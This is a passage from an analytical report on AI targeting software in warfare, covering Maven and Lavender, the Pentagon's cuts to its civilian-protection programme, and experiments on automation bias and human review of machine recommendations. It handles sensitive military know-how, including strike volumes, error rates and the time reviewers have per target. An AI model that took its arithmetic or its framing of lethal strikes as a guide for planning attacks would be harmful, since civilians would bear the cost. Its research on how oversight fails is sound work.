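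Even if the software makes people more accurate, it can lead to more wrong strikes by increasing the total number of strikes. For example, if a force goes from 100 strikes with a 4 per cent error rate to 1,000 with a 2 per cent error rate, its strikes on the wrong target rise from 4 to 20. Shanahan defends the technology but questions the boast of hitting 1,000 targets a day, because hitting the right ten might achieve more. In his experience, commanders run out of planned targets about two weeks into any war and start asking for more.

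Defenders can answer that war often leaves little time. The law allows for this by requiring only precautions that are feasible in the circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force may not use this allowance if it created the time pressure by choosing a faster method of attack. General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's use in support of Ukraine, believes that the enemy makes the choice: "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this." His answer is convincing for a missile launcher about to fire, but much weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for ten years, because an attacker can usually wait another day for a new photograph.

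Critics also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little understanding of why the software had flagged each target. Human Rights Watch cites a 2024 report, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, on how people trust software too much, particularly when its output matches their expectations. An officer who expects to find a barracks may therefore be the least likely to question software that labels a building as one.

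Shanahan replies that analysts without software have biases too. The targeter's quick acceptance also doesn't prove carelessness, because he may have been looking at obvious tanks. It matters more whether he would also have clicked "accept" on a tractor, which experiments can test more directly than anecdotes can.

Another dispute concerns the law. Human Rights Watch argues that distinction and proportionality require judgments about a particular situation, which statistical inference cannot replace. A model might forecast that an attack on an ammunition warehouse will kill six people in a clinic across the road. Whether six deaths are excessive depends on how much the warehouse matters to the campaign, and no data set contains the correct answer. Scoring people on how likely they are to be fighters raises a similar difficulty. If 90 per cent of people with a certain score are fighters, a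 commander who attacks all of them should expect one in ten to be a civilian, and the rules on positive identification do not specify what percentage would be acceptable.

Some legal writers see more room for calculation. *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanization and Objectivization* (2026), a book chapter, argues that AI is likely to make some elements of distinction, proportionality and precautions more objective. Armed forces already use numbers in these judgments, as in the American collateral damage estimate. Jessica Dorsey's *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* traces this practice back to the Vietnam War, though Dorsey treats it as a warning. *Targeting at Machine Speed*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, takes a middle position in which AI assists with proportionality assessments but does not replace them. The case for software is strongest on questions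 of fact, such as whether there is a clinic across the road, and weakest on value judgments, such as how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in destroying a warehouse.

The two sides also disagree about testing. AI companies set most of their own safety tests for language models, and Shoker and Dorsey point out that these tests do not cover the law of war or military decision support. They want armed forces to test the whole system, including the data, the screen, the officers and the pace of work. Human Rights Watch adds that data from one war may be a poor guide to the next, which fits Maven's drop from 70 to 30 per cent in the Philippines. The organisation calls for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states have safeguards.

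Defenders of the technology point to the disadvantages of going without it. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon adviser, observes that drones also disturbed many people but have helped Ukraine survive. Manson replies that the promise of a human decision is not enough, and that the public needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where commanders chose not to use it. Shanahan largely agrees with the critics about testing. He would have preferred a period of experiments before language models were used in combat, and is not convinced that the Pentagon evaluated them independently.

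### Four tests of meaningful review

American policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Shanahan says people can debate the meaning of that phrase all day. A more useful standard treats review as meaningful if the reviewer has the information, time and authority to reject a recommendation, and does reject bad ones. These four tests give different results for Maven in Iran and Lavender in Gaza, and neither side's argument passes all four on the public evidence.

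The reviewer needs evidence beyond the recommendation itself. When Maven labels a truck, an analyst can check the label against the picture. Checking is harder if the officer sees only a ranked list or a summary. Lavender's scores are also harder to check, because the evidence lies in phone records and contacts. The Israeli military says that its analysts examine such evidence independently, but officers who used the system described a much less thorough check. Human Rights Watch lists secrecy, poor documentation and lack of training among the reasons why users cannot see how a system reached its result. An armed force could remedy these without changing the model.

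Those who argue that a human decision keeps AI targeting under control have a reasonable case for targets planned in advance, since staff may have had years to build the file and a day or two for a final check. That time helps only if they use it to look for changes. For targets that appear during operations, Shanahan says the whole process can take less than ten minutes. The reported reviews of about 20 seconds in Gaza would be too short for any suspect whose identity was in doubt.

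On paper, authority is the defenders' strongest point, because commanders and senior officials can refuse any strike that needs their approval. But the analysts who know the evidence best usually rank much lower. Their objections count only if they can stop the file from moving up, or reach someone who will, even when the command is demanding more targets.

Neither military has published how many of the software's recommendations its reviewers reject. A useful record must also show how many wrong recommendations they approve, because reviewers who reject the same number can catch very different numbers of errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and two reviewers each reject 50. One chooses carefully and rejects 45 of the wrong ones, leaving 55. The other chooses at random and rejects only about five of them, leaving about 95.

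Lavender reportedly had an error rate of about 10 per cent in a hand-checked sample, which gives a rough benchmark for human review. If reviewers rejected far fewer than one in ten targets from similar lists, they were missing most of the errors. The critics' description of review as an empty formality would be hard to defend if reviewers rejected about one in ten and most of those rejections were correct.

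### The facts on which the views part

Much of the disagreement would narrow if armed forces released, or allowed outsiders to collect, answers to these questions:

1. **What do reviewers look at?** Defenders assume that they consult recent images and other independent evidence. Critics suspect that many see little more than the software's own label or summary.
2. **Where does the saved time go?** Staff logs could show whether analysts now spend longer on each target, or whether commanders have used the time for more strikes.
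3. **How often do reviewers stop a bad recommendation?** Defenders need a high rate under wartime pressure, including cases where the software looks confident.
4. **Do people with the software make fewer mistakes than people without it?** The comparison has to use the same kinds of targets, at the pace of a real campaign.
5. **Does any gain in accuracy outweigh the added strikes?** If the error rate halves while the number of strikes more than doubles, the number of wrong strikes still rises.

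## Do civilian-protection bodies save lives? Three views

One purpose of CHMR, the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme, was to involve someone outside the strike team who might catch a mistake that everyone in the approval chain had taken from the same outdated file. The programme placed advisers in the regional commands and opened a small hub near Washington, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, for training, data and research. CERL (2025), a research centre on ethics and the rule of law, traces the programme to the first Trump administration, when Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered a review of civilian casualties in the campaign against Islamic State. Lloyd Austin, defense secretary under President Biden, issued the programme's action plan in 2022, a year after the Kabul drone strike that killed ten civilians.

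Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, has cut most of the programme's staff. The programme's supporters say the cuts will lead to civilian deaths. Hegseth and his allies say that the law of war already protects civilians and that extra review slows forces and prolongs wars. A third group doubts that the programme ever had much power, and some in this group think the programme mainly made American wars look more acceptable.

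### How the staff could prevent harm

Wes Bryant, a former Air Force targeting specialist, led the centre's work on assessing civilian harm until the 2025 cuts forced him out. He and other former staff describe work that begins long before a strike. At each command, civilian environment teams mapped where people lived and which services they depended on, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, an article by a staff member of the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC). In the earlier example of the ammunition warehouse, the analysts who built the target file were looking for ammunition, while a mapping team would ask whether displaced families had moved into the workshop next door or whether the blast would cut a power line to a hospital across town. The ordinary collateral damage estimate covers only the area the weapon can reach, so it would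 leave out the hospital's loss of power.

The advisers also checked and updated no-strike lists. Former staff told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that in a fully staffed programme this work would have started months before the Iran war, when planners probably received their first orders. Checking a list of schools and clinics takes weeks, so it cannot be done in the minutes before a strike on a moving target.

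Some advisers served as a red team and challenged the identification of a target. An analyst who has spent a month building a file on an enemy barracks tends to read new evidence as confirming that the building is a barracks. A colleague with no stake in the file may question that identification if, for example, the site has a playground. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reports that Joint Special Operations Command, which runs some of the most sensitive American raids and strikes, wrote its own training on such biases and included it in mission rehearsals.

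After a strike, assessment cells collected reports of civilian deaths and looked for patterns, so that one command could learn from another's mistakes. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) gives an example of what a military can forget. The Saudi-led coalition bombed a detention complex in Yemen with an American weapon, to widespread outrage. In April 2025 the United States bombed the same complex, which held migrants, and killed dozens of people. A record of the first attack in the site's file might have prevented the second, but it is uncertain whether a full staff would have added one or whether anyone would have read it.

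Supporters say that civilian-protection work also helps the military, since a missile that hits a school has missed the enemy. Matt Isler, a retired Air Force brigadier general who led air operations against Islamic State in Mosul, calls effectiveness and limiting civilian harm "two sides of the same coin", as quoted by CIVIC's Madison Hunke. Joseph Votel, the former head of Central Command, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that heavy civilian casualties can undermine the mission. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch said in the Daily Herald's *Pentagon moves to gut operations focused on reducing civilian harm* that the work took more than two decades to build, "and it's gone in an instant".

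The most telling support came from serving commanders, whose operations any delays would have hurt most. Early in 2025 Hegseth gave them three options: cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. None chose abolition, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Nine chose the 65 per cent cut, which kept the most staff. The other two, who run the nuclear arsenal and cyber operations, rejected all three and asked to keep the whole programme. Their commands carry out few air strikes, so Central Command's answer is more informative. Its leaders wrote that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification and reduced battlespace awareness". General Erik Kurilla, then its commander, had asked for members of the programme to take part in targeting.

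Commanders sometimes defend staff just because the staff are theirs. But officers who thought the advisers were slowing them down had an easy chance to get rid of them, because the defense secretary plainly wanted to hear that complaint. The published passages of their memos include no count of strikes that the advisers changed.

### The case for closing them

Hegseth has mostly attacked restrictive rules in general and said less about the advisers' work. At his confirmation hearing he told senators, "We follow rules, but we don't need burdensome rules of engagement", as quoted in *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields*. In September 2025 he promised hundreds of generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, an end to "stupid rules of engagement", in a speech that Just Security examined. After the Minab strike he said that "no nation takes more precautions" than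 the United States, The Independent reported.

The Army made the narrower argument that the programme was redundant. In February 2025 its acting secretary recommended that Congress repeal the law behind it, and a draft Army memo proposed moving money to "lethality and combat readiness" from work that other commands already did. The Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior officers, disagreed that the programme was redundant. Part of its work did overlap with that of intelligence staff, who already keep the no-strike list, and certified analysts, who already estimate collateral damage. But the overlap is small where it matters most, because a collateral damage estimate cannot detect a misidentified target.

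David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, developed the argument about speed soon after the 2022 plan appeared, in the Defense Opinion article *In a Dangerous World, New Pentagon Mitigation Plan Would Hobble U.S. Forces*. He wrote that the plan was based on wars against insurgents, in which American aircraft flew unopposed and staff had time to study each target. Against China or Russia, he argued, units would have to decide quickly and often alone. New layers of review would slow them, and some crews would choose not to attack rather than ask permission and be refused. He believes that an overly strict standard on civilian casualties prolonged the war against Islamic State and gave the group more time to commit atrocities.

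Restraint could in principle increase civilian deaths by prolonging a campaign. In a hypothetical campaign that kills 10 civilians a week for 20 weeks, 200 die. If extra review cuts the weekly toll to 6 but doubles the campaign's length, the total rises to 240. In general, extra review that lowers the weekly toll by a share *r* saves lives if the campaign lasts less than 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) times as long as it otherwise would. With a 40 per cent reduction, the break-even point is about 1.67 times the original length.

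Deptula does not estimate how much longer the war against Islamic State lasted, or how much of the delay came from rules about civilians. Contrary to Deptula, *The Human Factor* (2022) argues that different planning for the battles of Mosul and Raqqa could have spared many civilians without making the forces less effective. Deptula's objection also applies better to approval layers than to advisers. Bryant says that the programme's staff took no part in strike decisions and had no power of legal review. A commander in a hurry could go ahead without them. Advice can still cause delay if commanders feel they must wait for it. A retired Army lawyer with 34 years' service also warned in the Lieber Institute's *Mind the Gap* that mitigation teams with their own reporting lines would add to the friction between headquarters and the units below them.

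Opponents also expect the enemy to adapt. The Federalist Society's *Refocus Civilian Harm Mitigation on Fighting Enemy War Crimes*, a February 2025 essay, argues that most civilian deaths in American operations happen because enemies hide behind civilians, and that a policy focused on American mistakes rewards the practice and will lead to "greater civilian harm in the long run". Its main example is Hamas, which counted on civilian deaths to put pressure on Israel. That is a reason to worry about limits an enemy can see and exploit, but an enemy can't exploit a red team quietly checking whether a building is still a barracks. The law's proportionality rule also creates some incentive to use human shields, and no opponent quoted here proposes to drop it.

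The underlying disagreement is about how much protection is enough. Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force lawyer whom Deptula quotes, points out that a strike can be lawful even if the attacker is nearly certain that civilians will die. In its 2023 instruction on civilian harm, the Pentagon went further and told commanders to consider alternatives to attacks that endanger civilians "even when the attack would be lawful". Opponents who say that existing procedures suffice may mean that American strikes are legal, while supporters are asking whether fewer people could have died, so both can be right about the same strike.

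### The dismissal of the senior military lawyers

If the military relies on existing procedures alone to protect civilians, the lawyers who advise on those procedures become more important. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. The Navy's top lawyer had retired a few weeks before, so all three posts were vacant at the same time. These officers, the judge advocates general, give legal advice to the leaders of their services and do not normally review individual strikes.

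Hegseth told Fox News that the new lawyers should give sound constitutional advice and not be "roadblocks to anything". The next day he said he meant roadblocks to a commander-in-chief's orders. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?*, he also planned to lower the posts from three stars to two. Congress had raised them in 2006, after detainee scandals in which the lawyers' warnings about abusive treatment had not reached the top of the government.

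Complaints about over-cautious lawyers predate Hegseth. David French, a former Army lawyer, wrote in 2015 that the rules had taken combat decisions from experienced soldiers and given them to less experienced lawyers. Charles Pede, a former head of the Army's legal corps, warned in 2021 that two decades of counterterrorism had taught both commanders and lawyers to mistake restrictive policies for the law. Neither complaint easily justifies the dismissals. French himself wrote afterwards that "dismissing JAG officers doesn't change the rules" but can make the advice worse. Dunlap accepts that an administration may choose leaders to carry out its lawful policies, but he stressed that political and military leaders, not lawyers, set the rules of engagement. He called the loss of a star a "disastrous message".

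Others suspected a worse motive for the dismissals. The ABA Journal's *Top military lawyers are fired; will replacements allow more aggressive battlefield approach?* reported that Rosa Brooks, a law professor at Georgetown, called them "what you do when you're planning to break the law". A letter published by Senator Hirono's office predicted a chilling effect on every military lawyer, the same phrase that critics of the civilian-protection programme had used about its effect on commanders. Both groups seem right to assume that officers notice which kind of caution their superiors punish.

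The dismissals could affect civilian casualties even if lawyers at Central Command keep reviewing targets, because lawyers who expect trouble for objecting may object less often. Nobody has measured whether they do. The dismissals still weaken the opponents' position, because Hegseth was removing senior officials who upheld the existing procedures while calling further protection unnecessary.

### Too weak, or a source of cover

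Some of the programme's critics want more protection for civilians but doubt that the programme could have provided it. Thompson and her co-authors want to keep the programme but describe its record under President Biden as poor. The military acknowledged very few of the civilian deaths that outsiders reported, and often made few or no condolence payments, even though Congress had set aside millions of dollars for them.

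Their strongest example is Israel. While the Pentagon was hiring staff to reduce civilian harm, the Biden administration kept arming Israel during a war that was killing huge numbers of civilians in Gaza. Thompson and colleagues quote two civil society organisations that called this support "virtually unconditional". The Federalist Society's essay makes the opposite criticism, that Biden withheld munitions from Israel, and he did withhold some. The programme had little to do with either choice. Its plan called for assessments of how well each ally protects civilians, but the Pentagon did not finish the standards for them until October 2024, a year into the war. It issued interim guidance on helping allies reduce harm on 17 January 2025, three days before Biden left office. Even a finished assessment would have been only advice to the political leaders who decide on arms transfers.

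That example shows how narrow the programme's reach was, but not whether advisers prevented deaths in American strikes. An office with no say over bombs sent to another country can still stop an American strike from hitting the wrong house in Syria.

Samuel Moyn, who wrote a book on how the United States made its wars more humane, raised a more fundamental objection in Responsible Statecraft's *'Sweeping' DoD plan to mitigate civilian harm merely humanizes endless war* (2022). He argued that rules for more compassionate operations also legitimise them. If a cleaner war is easier to continue, it may kill more people in total. Deptula's argument also involves fewer deaths a week over more weeks, but he thinks restraint prolongs wars by slowing the military, while Moyn thinks it does so by reducing public opposition. Events since 2025 count against Moyn's version, since the administration cut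 most of the programme's staff and money and still launched large campaigns in Yemen and Iran. The programme was clearly not necessary for war, although it may have made earlier wars easier to defend.

Bryant now makes a similar charge about what remains of his old office. In The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), he says the Pentagon keeps the centre mainly so that it can say it is following the law. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, lent this some support when he told the inspector general that the department was obeying the law because the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the law also gives the centre specific tasks. In April 2026 Colby proposed restoring about 70 posts across the programme. He said they were needed to investigate harm, report to Congress and pay victims,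 all of which happen after a strike, though regional commands could also rebuild their own teams.

### Whether advice without a veto can change a strike

An adviser can be useful even though the commander can ignore the advice. Commanders can also ignore their lawyers, and much of the targeting process consists of people without a veto telling someone with authority what they know. A former battalion commander wrote in War on the Rocks that in Iraq his side frequently cancelled strikes because of civilians, under the ordinary collateral damage process. Opponents can fairly cite this as evidence that the existing system works, but it also shows that relevant information can stop an attack if it arrives in time.

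For advice to save lives, an adviser has to see the target in time, notice what is wrong with it and persuade the commander. The share of bad strikes stopped is roughly:

share stopped = share seen in time × share of errors noticed × share of warnings heeded

When commanders are willing to listen, giving advisers access to more targets prevents more bad strikes than giving them a veto. Suppose a command's target lists contain 100 mistakes. Advisers see 60 of them in time and recognise half, which gives 30 warnings. If the commander heeds 80 per cent of the warnings, they prevent 24 bad strikes. A veto would raise this to 30. Letting the advisers see every target, with no veto, would raise it to 40.

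If the commander instead heeds only one warning in ten, advice stops 3 of the 100 bad strikes, while a veto would stop 30. The effect of advice therefore depends heavily on what the warning is about. Commanders have good reason to heed a warning that the target is a school because, as officers told the inspector general, hitting the wrong target wastes a weapon and can damage an alliance. A warning that a lawful strike will kill too many civilians is easier to dismiss, particularly under a defense secretary who treats caution as weakness. The supporters' case is thus strongest on mistaken identity, and the sceptics' case is strongest on how many deaths a government is willing to accept.

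Bryant's experience fits this. He called Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, a model because Bradley ordered reviews of strikes that had gone wrong and used them to impose changes. The reviewers' advice became orders because Bradley, as commander, wanted it. Later, as head of Special Operations Command, Bradley defended a second strike on a suspected drug boat that killed the survivors of the first. Better maps and more accurate lists would not have changed that attack, because it depended on whom the United States was willing to kill.

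Staff numbers limit the first term in the formula. At the Iran campaign's early pace, a single adviser checking every target would have had about two minutes for each. Software that produces more targets leaves less time for each one unless the staff grows too or other software does some of the checking.

### What each view predicts

Supporters and opponents have both made forecasts, though loosely. Most sceptics have not, so their row in this table follows from their argument.

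| View | If the body is created | If it loses most of its staff | If it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | Fewer civilian deaths per strike, chiefly because forces misidentify fewer targets | More deaths per strike as maps and lists go out of date | A further rise, as forces repeat old mistakes |
| Opponents | Slower operations, longer wars and more human shields, so more deaths over time | No more mistakes than before, and faster operations | The same, with fewer deaths in the long run |
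| Sceptics | Little change unless leaders also tighten their policies | Little change, since deaths follow orders and strike rules | Little change, but the government loses some cover |

Total deaths alone are not enough to judge between these forecasts. A government that doubles its strikes will probably kill more civilians even if each strike is as careful as before. Deaths per strike are a better measure, and the share of deaths that come from misidentified targets is better still, because advisers should have the most effect on those deaths. Opponents would also need figures for whole campaigns, since they expect shorter wars to save lives.

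Timing also makes the effect of the staff cuts hard to isolate. In early 2025 the administration was cutting staff while letting commanders approve more strikes themselves and widening the range of people they could target (The Intercept, April 2025). If deaths then rose, supporters could blame the missing staff and sceptics could blame the looser rules. Comparing commands that kept their advisers with commands that lost them, under the same rules and with similar targets, would help to separate the two effects.

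Official casualty counts may even rise when civilian deaths fall. An office that investigates reports of civilian deaths will confirm some that the military would otherwise have missed, so the official toll can rise when the office opens and fall when it closes, even if the number of civilians killed stays the same. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal departments for Congress, asked the Pentagon to set goals and measures for the effects of its plan, but the Pentagon, then under Biden, refused.

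## Do reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Blanchard and Bruun argue that safeguards for decision-support software must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its recommendations, because a wrong one harms nobody until a person accepts it. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 doubted that human approval is enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experimental evidence is mixed. Civilians working on hard tasks often deferred to bad advice, even when it was random, but trainee officers who could see the evidence themselves mostly did not. Some soldiers trusted software less than they trusted people.

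Psychologists call the second tendency algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgment. It can be as deadly as automation bias. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the opposite error in two accidents in 2003, when Patriot air-defence batteries killed three people, partly because the automated identification failed and the crews usually favoured the automatic settings.

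### When people gave way to bad advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails, then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from what was described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

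Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers. Random advice on a two-way choice contradicts half of first answers, however skilled the person is, so if participants rarely changed an answer the adviser had confirmed, they gave way in about 46 per cent of disagreements. Some of those changes corrected mistakes. Participants also had little reason to stick with their own answers, since they had averaged only 53 per cent in the practice rounds, barely better than chance.

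People with a middling AI background changed about 25 per cent of their answers after advice from the algorithm, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the middle group's higher rate to the overconfidence that often comes with knowing a little about a subject.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found even more deference in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer, and had to fire a missile or withdraw.

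In a laboratory, 135 people reversed 58 per cent of the identifications the robot disagreed with, and 423 people online reversed 67 per cent. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, and the instructions had reminded them that errors could kill children. People who kept their first answer had been more confident in it than those who changed it.

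Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not model real military procedures. Once the symbol disappeared, though, participants could check the robot's assessment only against an uncertain memory. An officer who receives a score or a summary without access to the underlying evidence is in a similar position.

### What trainee officers and soldiers did

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, wrong AI advice led cadets to switch to a wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 18 per cent for the survey group. Both figures are adjusted for differences in practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex.

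The cadets may owe this to their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment cannot establish that, because people were not randomly assigned to West Point and the public had taken the test three years earlier. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against 52 per cent for the public, and more sceptical that AI is more accurate than people.

The 8 per cent figure includes only people who changed their minds. It leaves out any cadet who had already misidentified the aircraft when the software gave the same wrong answer, because that cadet had no reason to change anything. An officer who expects to find a barracks likewise has no reason to reconsider when the software identifies one.

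Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of trials, about the same as the public. This probably overstates the cadets' distrust. Each cadet saw five easier aircraft, and AI advice came with a little under half of them, which makes about 520 trials with advice. The published total is 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI confirmed the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

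Australian trainee officers largely ignored the machine's labels when Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested them in 2024 for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* The 81 trainees acted as gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of real object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

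The labels made no significant difference, whether right or wrong. In one set of clips, the trainees made many more mistakes when the approaching person carried a camera instead of a rifle, and correct labels did not fix this. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, so the trainees may have ignored them all. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

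The largest military sample comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt a real targeting system and tested it on Israeli military personnel. The two experiments had 2,015 participants, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The researchers found no automation bias. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, and that the gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

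That result is evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests. It is weaker evidence on whether they catch errors, because someone who is generally warier of software will reject good targets along with bad ones. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College likewise found that military trust in AI for strategic decisions depends on technical, operational and oversight conditions, but his experiment measured attitudes rather than error detection.

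| Experiment | Participants | Could they check the advice? | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 civilians | No, the symbol had gone | Reversed 58% and 67% of answers when random advice disagreed |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Only in some rounds | Changed 23% of answers after right or wrong advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | Yes, in the easier rounds | Wrong advice led to a wrong answer in about 8% of cases |
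| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Yes, on video | No significant effect |

Bad advice did the most damage where people could not check it, but the participants and tasks also differed, so the comparison only suggests that this was the cause. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 paper on a civilian experiment, shows that bad advice can mislead people even when they can see the evidence. Participants classified samples by their mix of dark and light cells, and the AI gave wrong advice on samples with 60 per cent dark cells. People working alone got only 4 per cent of those samples wrong, but people with the AI got about a third wrong, although they could see the same cells.

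### Warnings, explanations and a second reviewer

Half of the people who used the AI in that experiment were warned that it could make mistakes. They still got 32 per cent of the affected samples wrong, compared with 35 per cent for those who weren't warned. The warning helped more after the researchers took the AI away. The warned group then got 15 per cent wrong, while the unwarned group got 24 per cent wrong, as if they had learned the AI's mistake. A training slide about automation bias is therefore unlikely to help military reviewers much while they are using the software.

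Confidence labels had a clearer effect on the cadets. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible, but here the description was unrelated to how often the adviser was right. A confidence score on a target will mislead careful officers in the same way unless someone has checked it against results in similar conditions.

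Explanations made the Israeli participants more willing to use the software. When the researchers supplied more detailed information, the gap between human and AI recommendations disappeared. This is an improvement if the extra detail lets people tell good targets from bad ones, but if it only makes every recommendation look better researched, they will approve more bad targets too. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that prompting people to verify the output independently works better.

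Reviewers may catch more of the machine's errors if they decide before seeing its answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a 2026 paper on matching faces, reports that performance dropped steeply whenever the AI was wrong, and cites preliminary evidence that showing people the AI's advice after they make their own judgment reduces the problem. This order is unlikely to solve the problem completely, because the aircraft and robot experiments already used it. Maven's display reverses the order when it draws a box around an object before the analyst has looked at it.

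Tiredness also matters. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 experiment on finding undersea threats, tested software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve detection while people were alert. When they were tired, their detection with the software did not decline, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A tired analyst may therefore be less likely to ask a colleague for a second look when one is most needed.

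None of these experiments tested a second reviewer. The benefit would depend on how often both people miss the same error:

errors missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those also missed by the second

If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of the machine's errors and their mistakes are unrelated, 9 per cent of the errors get past both. If the second reviewer misses 80 per cent of the errors the first one missed, because both read the same outdated file, 24 per cent get through. The cadet experiment is a reason to hide the first reviewer's decision from the second. Cadets changed their answers about as often in response to a human analyst as to an algorithm, so a colleague's wrong conclusion may spread as easily as a computer's.

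### How much time a reviewer could have

The figure of 86 seconds per target assumes that 1,000 targets a day, roughly the American pace at the start of the Iran war, pass through a single queue. With several analysts working at once, the time available is:

minutes per target = 60 × analysts × hours each works ÷ targets

If 20 analysts each work 12 hours a day and split 1,000 targets between them, they can spend an average of 14.4 minutes on each target. If two analysts must check every target separately, each check can take 7.2 minutes. Maven can reportedly process 5,000 targets a day, which would leave the same 20 analysts 2.9 minutes per target, with only one analyst checking each.

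The 14.4 minutes is an upper limit, because it assumes that 20 reviewers do nothing else in a day. The number of reviewers is also an assumption, based on the Maven cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps exercises. The United States has not said how many people checked targets in Iran.

Staff had also examined many of the targets before the war, so the time spent on each may have varied widely around the average. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 targets need only a two-minute check for recent changes. Those checks take 1,600 minutes, leaving 12,800 for the other 200, or 64 minutes each. Careful review at this pace therefore depends on earlier work and on someone noticing which old files need more than two minutes.

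More time helps only if the reviewer has something to check. Participants in the robot experiments had unlimited time but still gave way, because they learned nothing new by looking longer at the unmarked picture. An officer with 14 minutes and only the software's summary has much the same problem. The cadets, by contrast, usually resisted wrong advice about aircraft they had seen for ten seconds or less. The roughly 20 seconds reported for some Lavender reviews might be enough to identify a tank, but not to check a suspect's phone records.

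### What the laboratory cannot show about a strike cell

Advice in the aircraft and robot experiments was wrong about half the time. A headquarters would probably soon stop using software that bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. Reviewers who have approved 200 correct targets in a row may therefore be more likely than the cadets were to miss the next bad one.

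Low stakes could distort the results in the other direction. The face-matching paper notes that mistakes in its experiments had no consequences, which may have made people less careful than they would be at work. But a real strike cell has a commander waiting for targets, and a needless delay may endanger troops. A commenter on Schneier on Security wondered whether the Israeli participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them.

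These experiments also provide little evidence about errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software did not prompt them. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* lists them alongside errors of commission, in which people accept wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues could measure only errors of commission, because in rounds without advice participants went straight to the next aircraft, with no chance to revise their answer.

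Targeting software often determines what a reviewer sees. War on the Rocks calls the resulting failure a "triage trap", in which the system filters out the alternatives and shows a single best target. If it labels a building a headquarters and omits a report that the occupants have moved out, the reviewer has nothing to compare the label with. Even a perfectly alert officer could approve that strike, so a test of alertness would not detect the problem.

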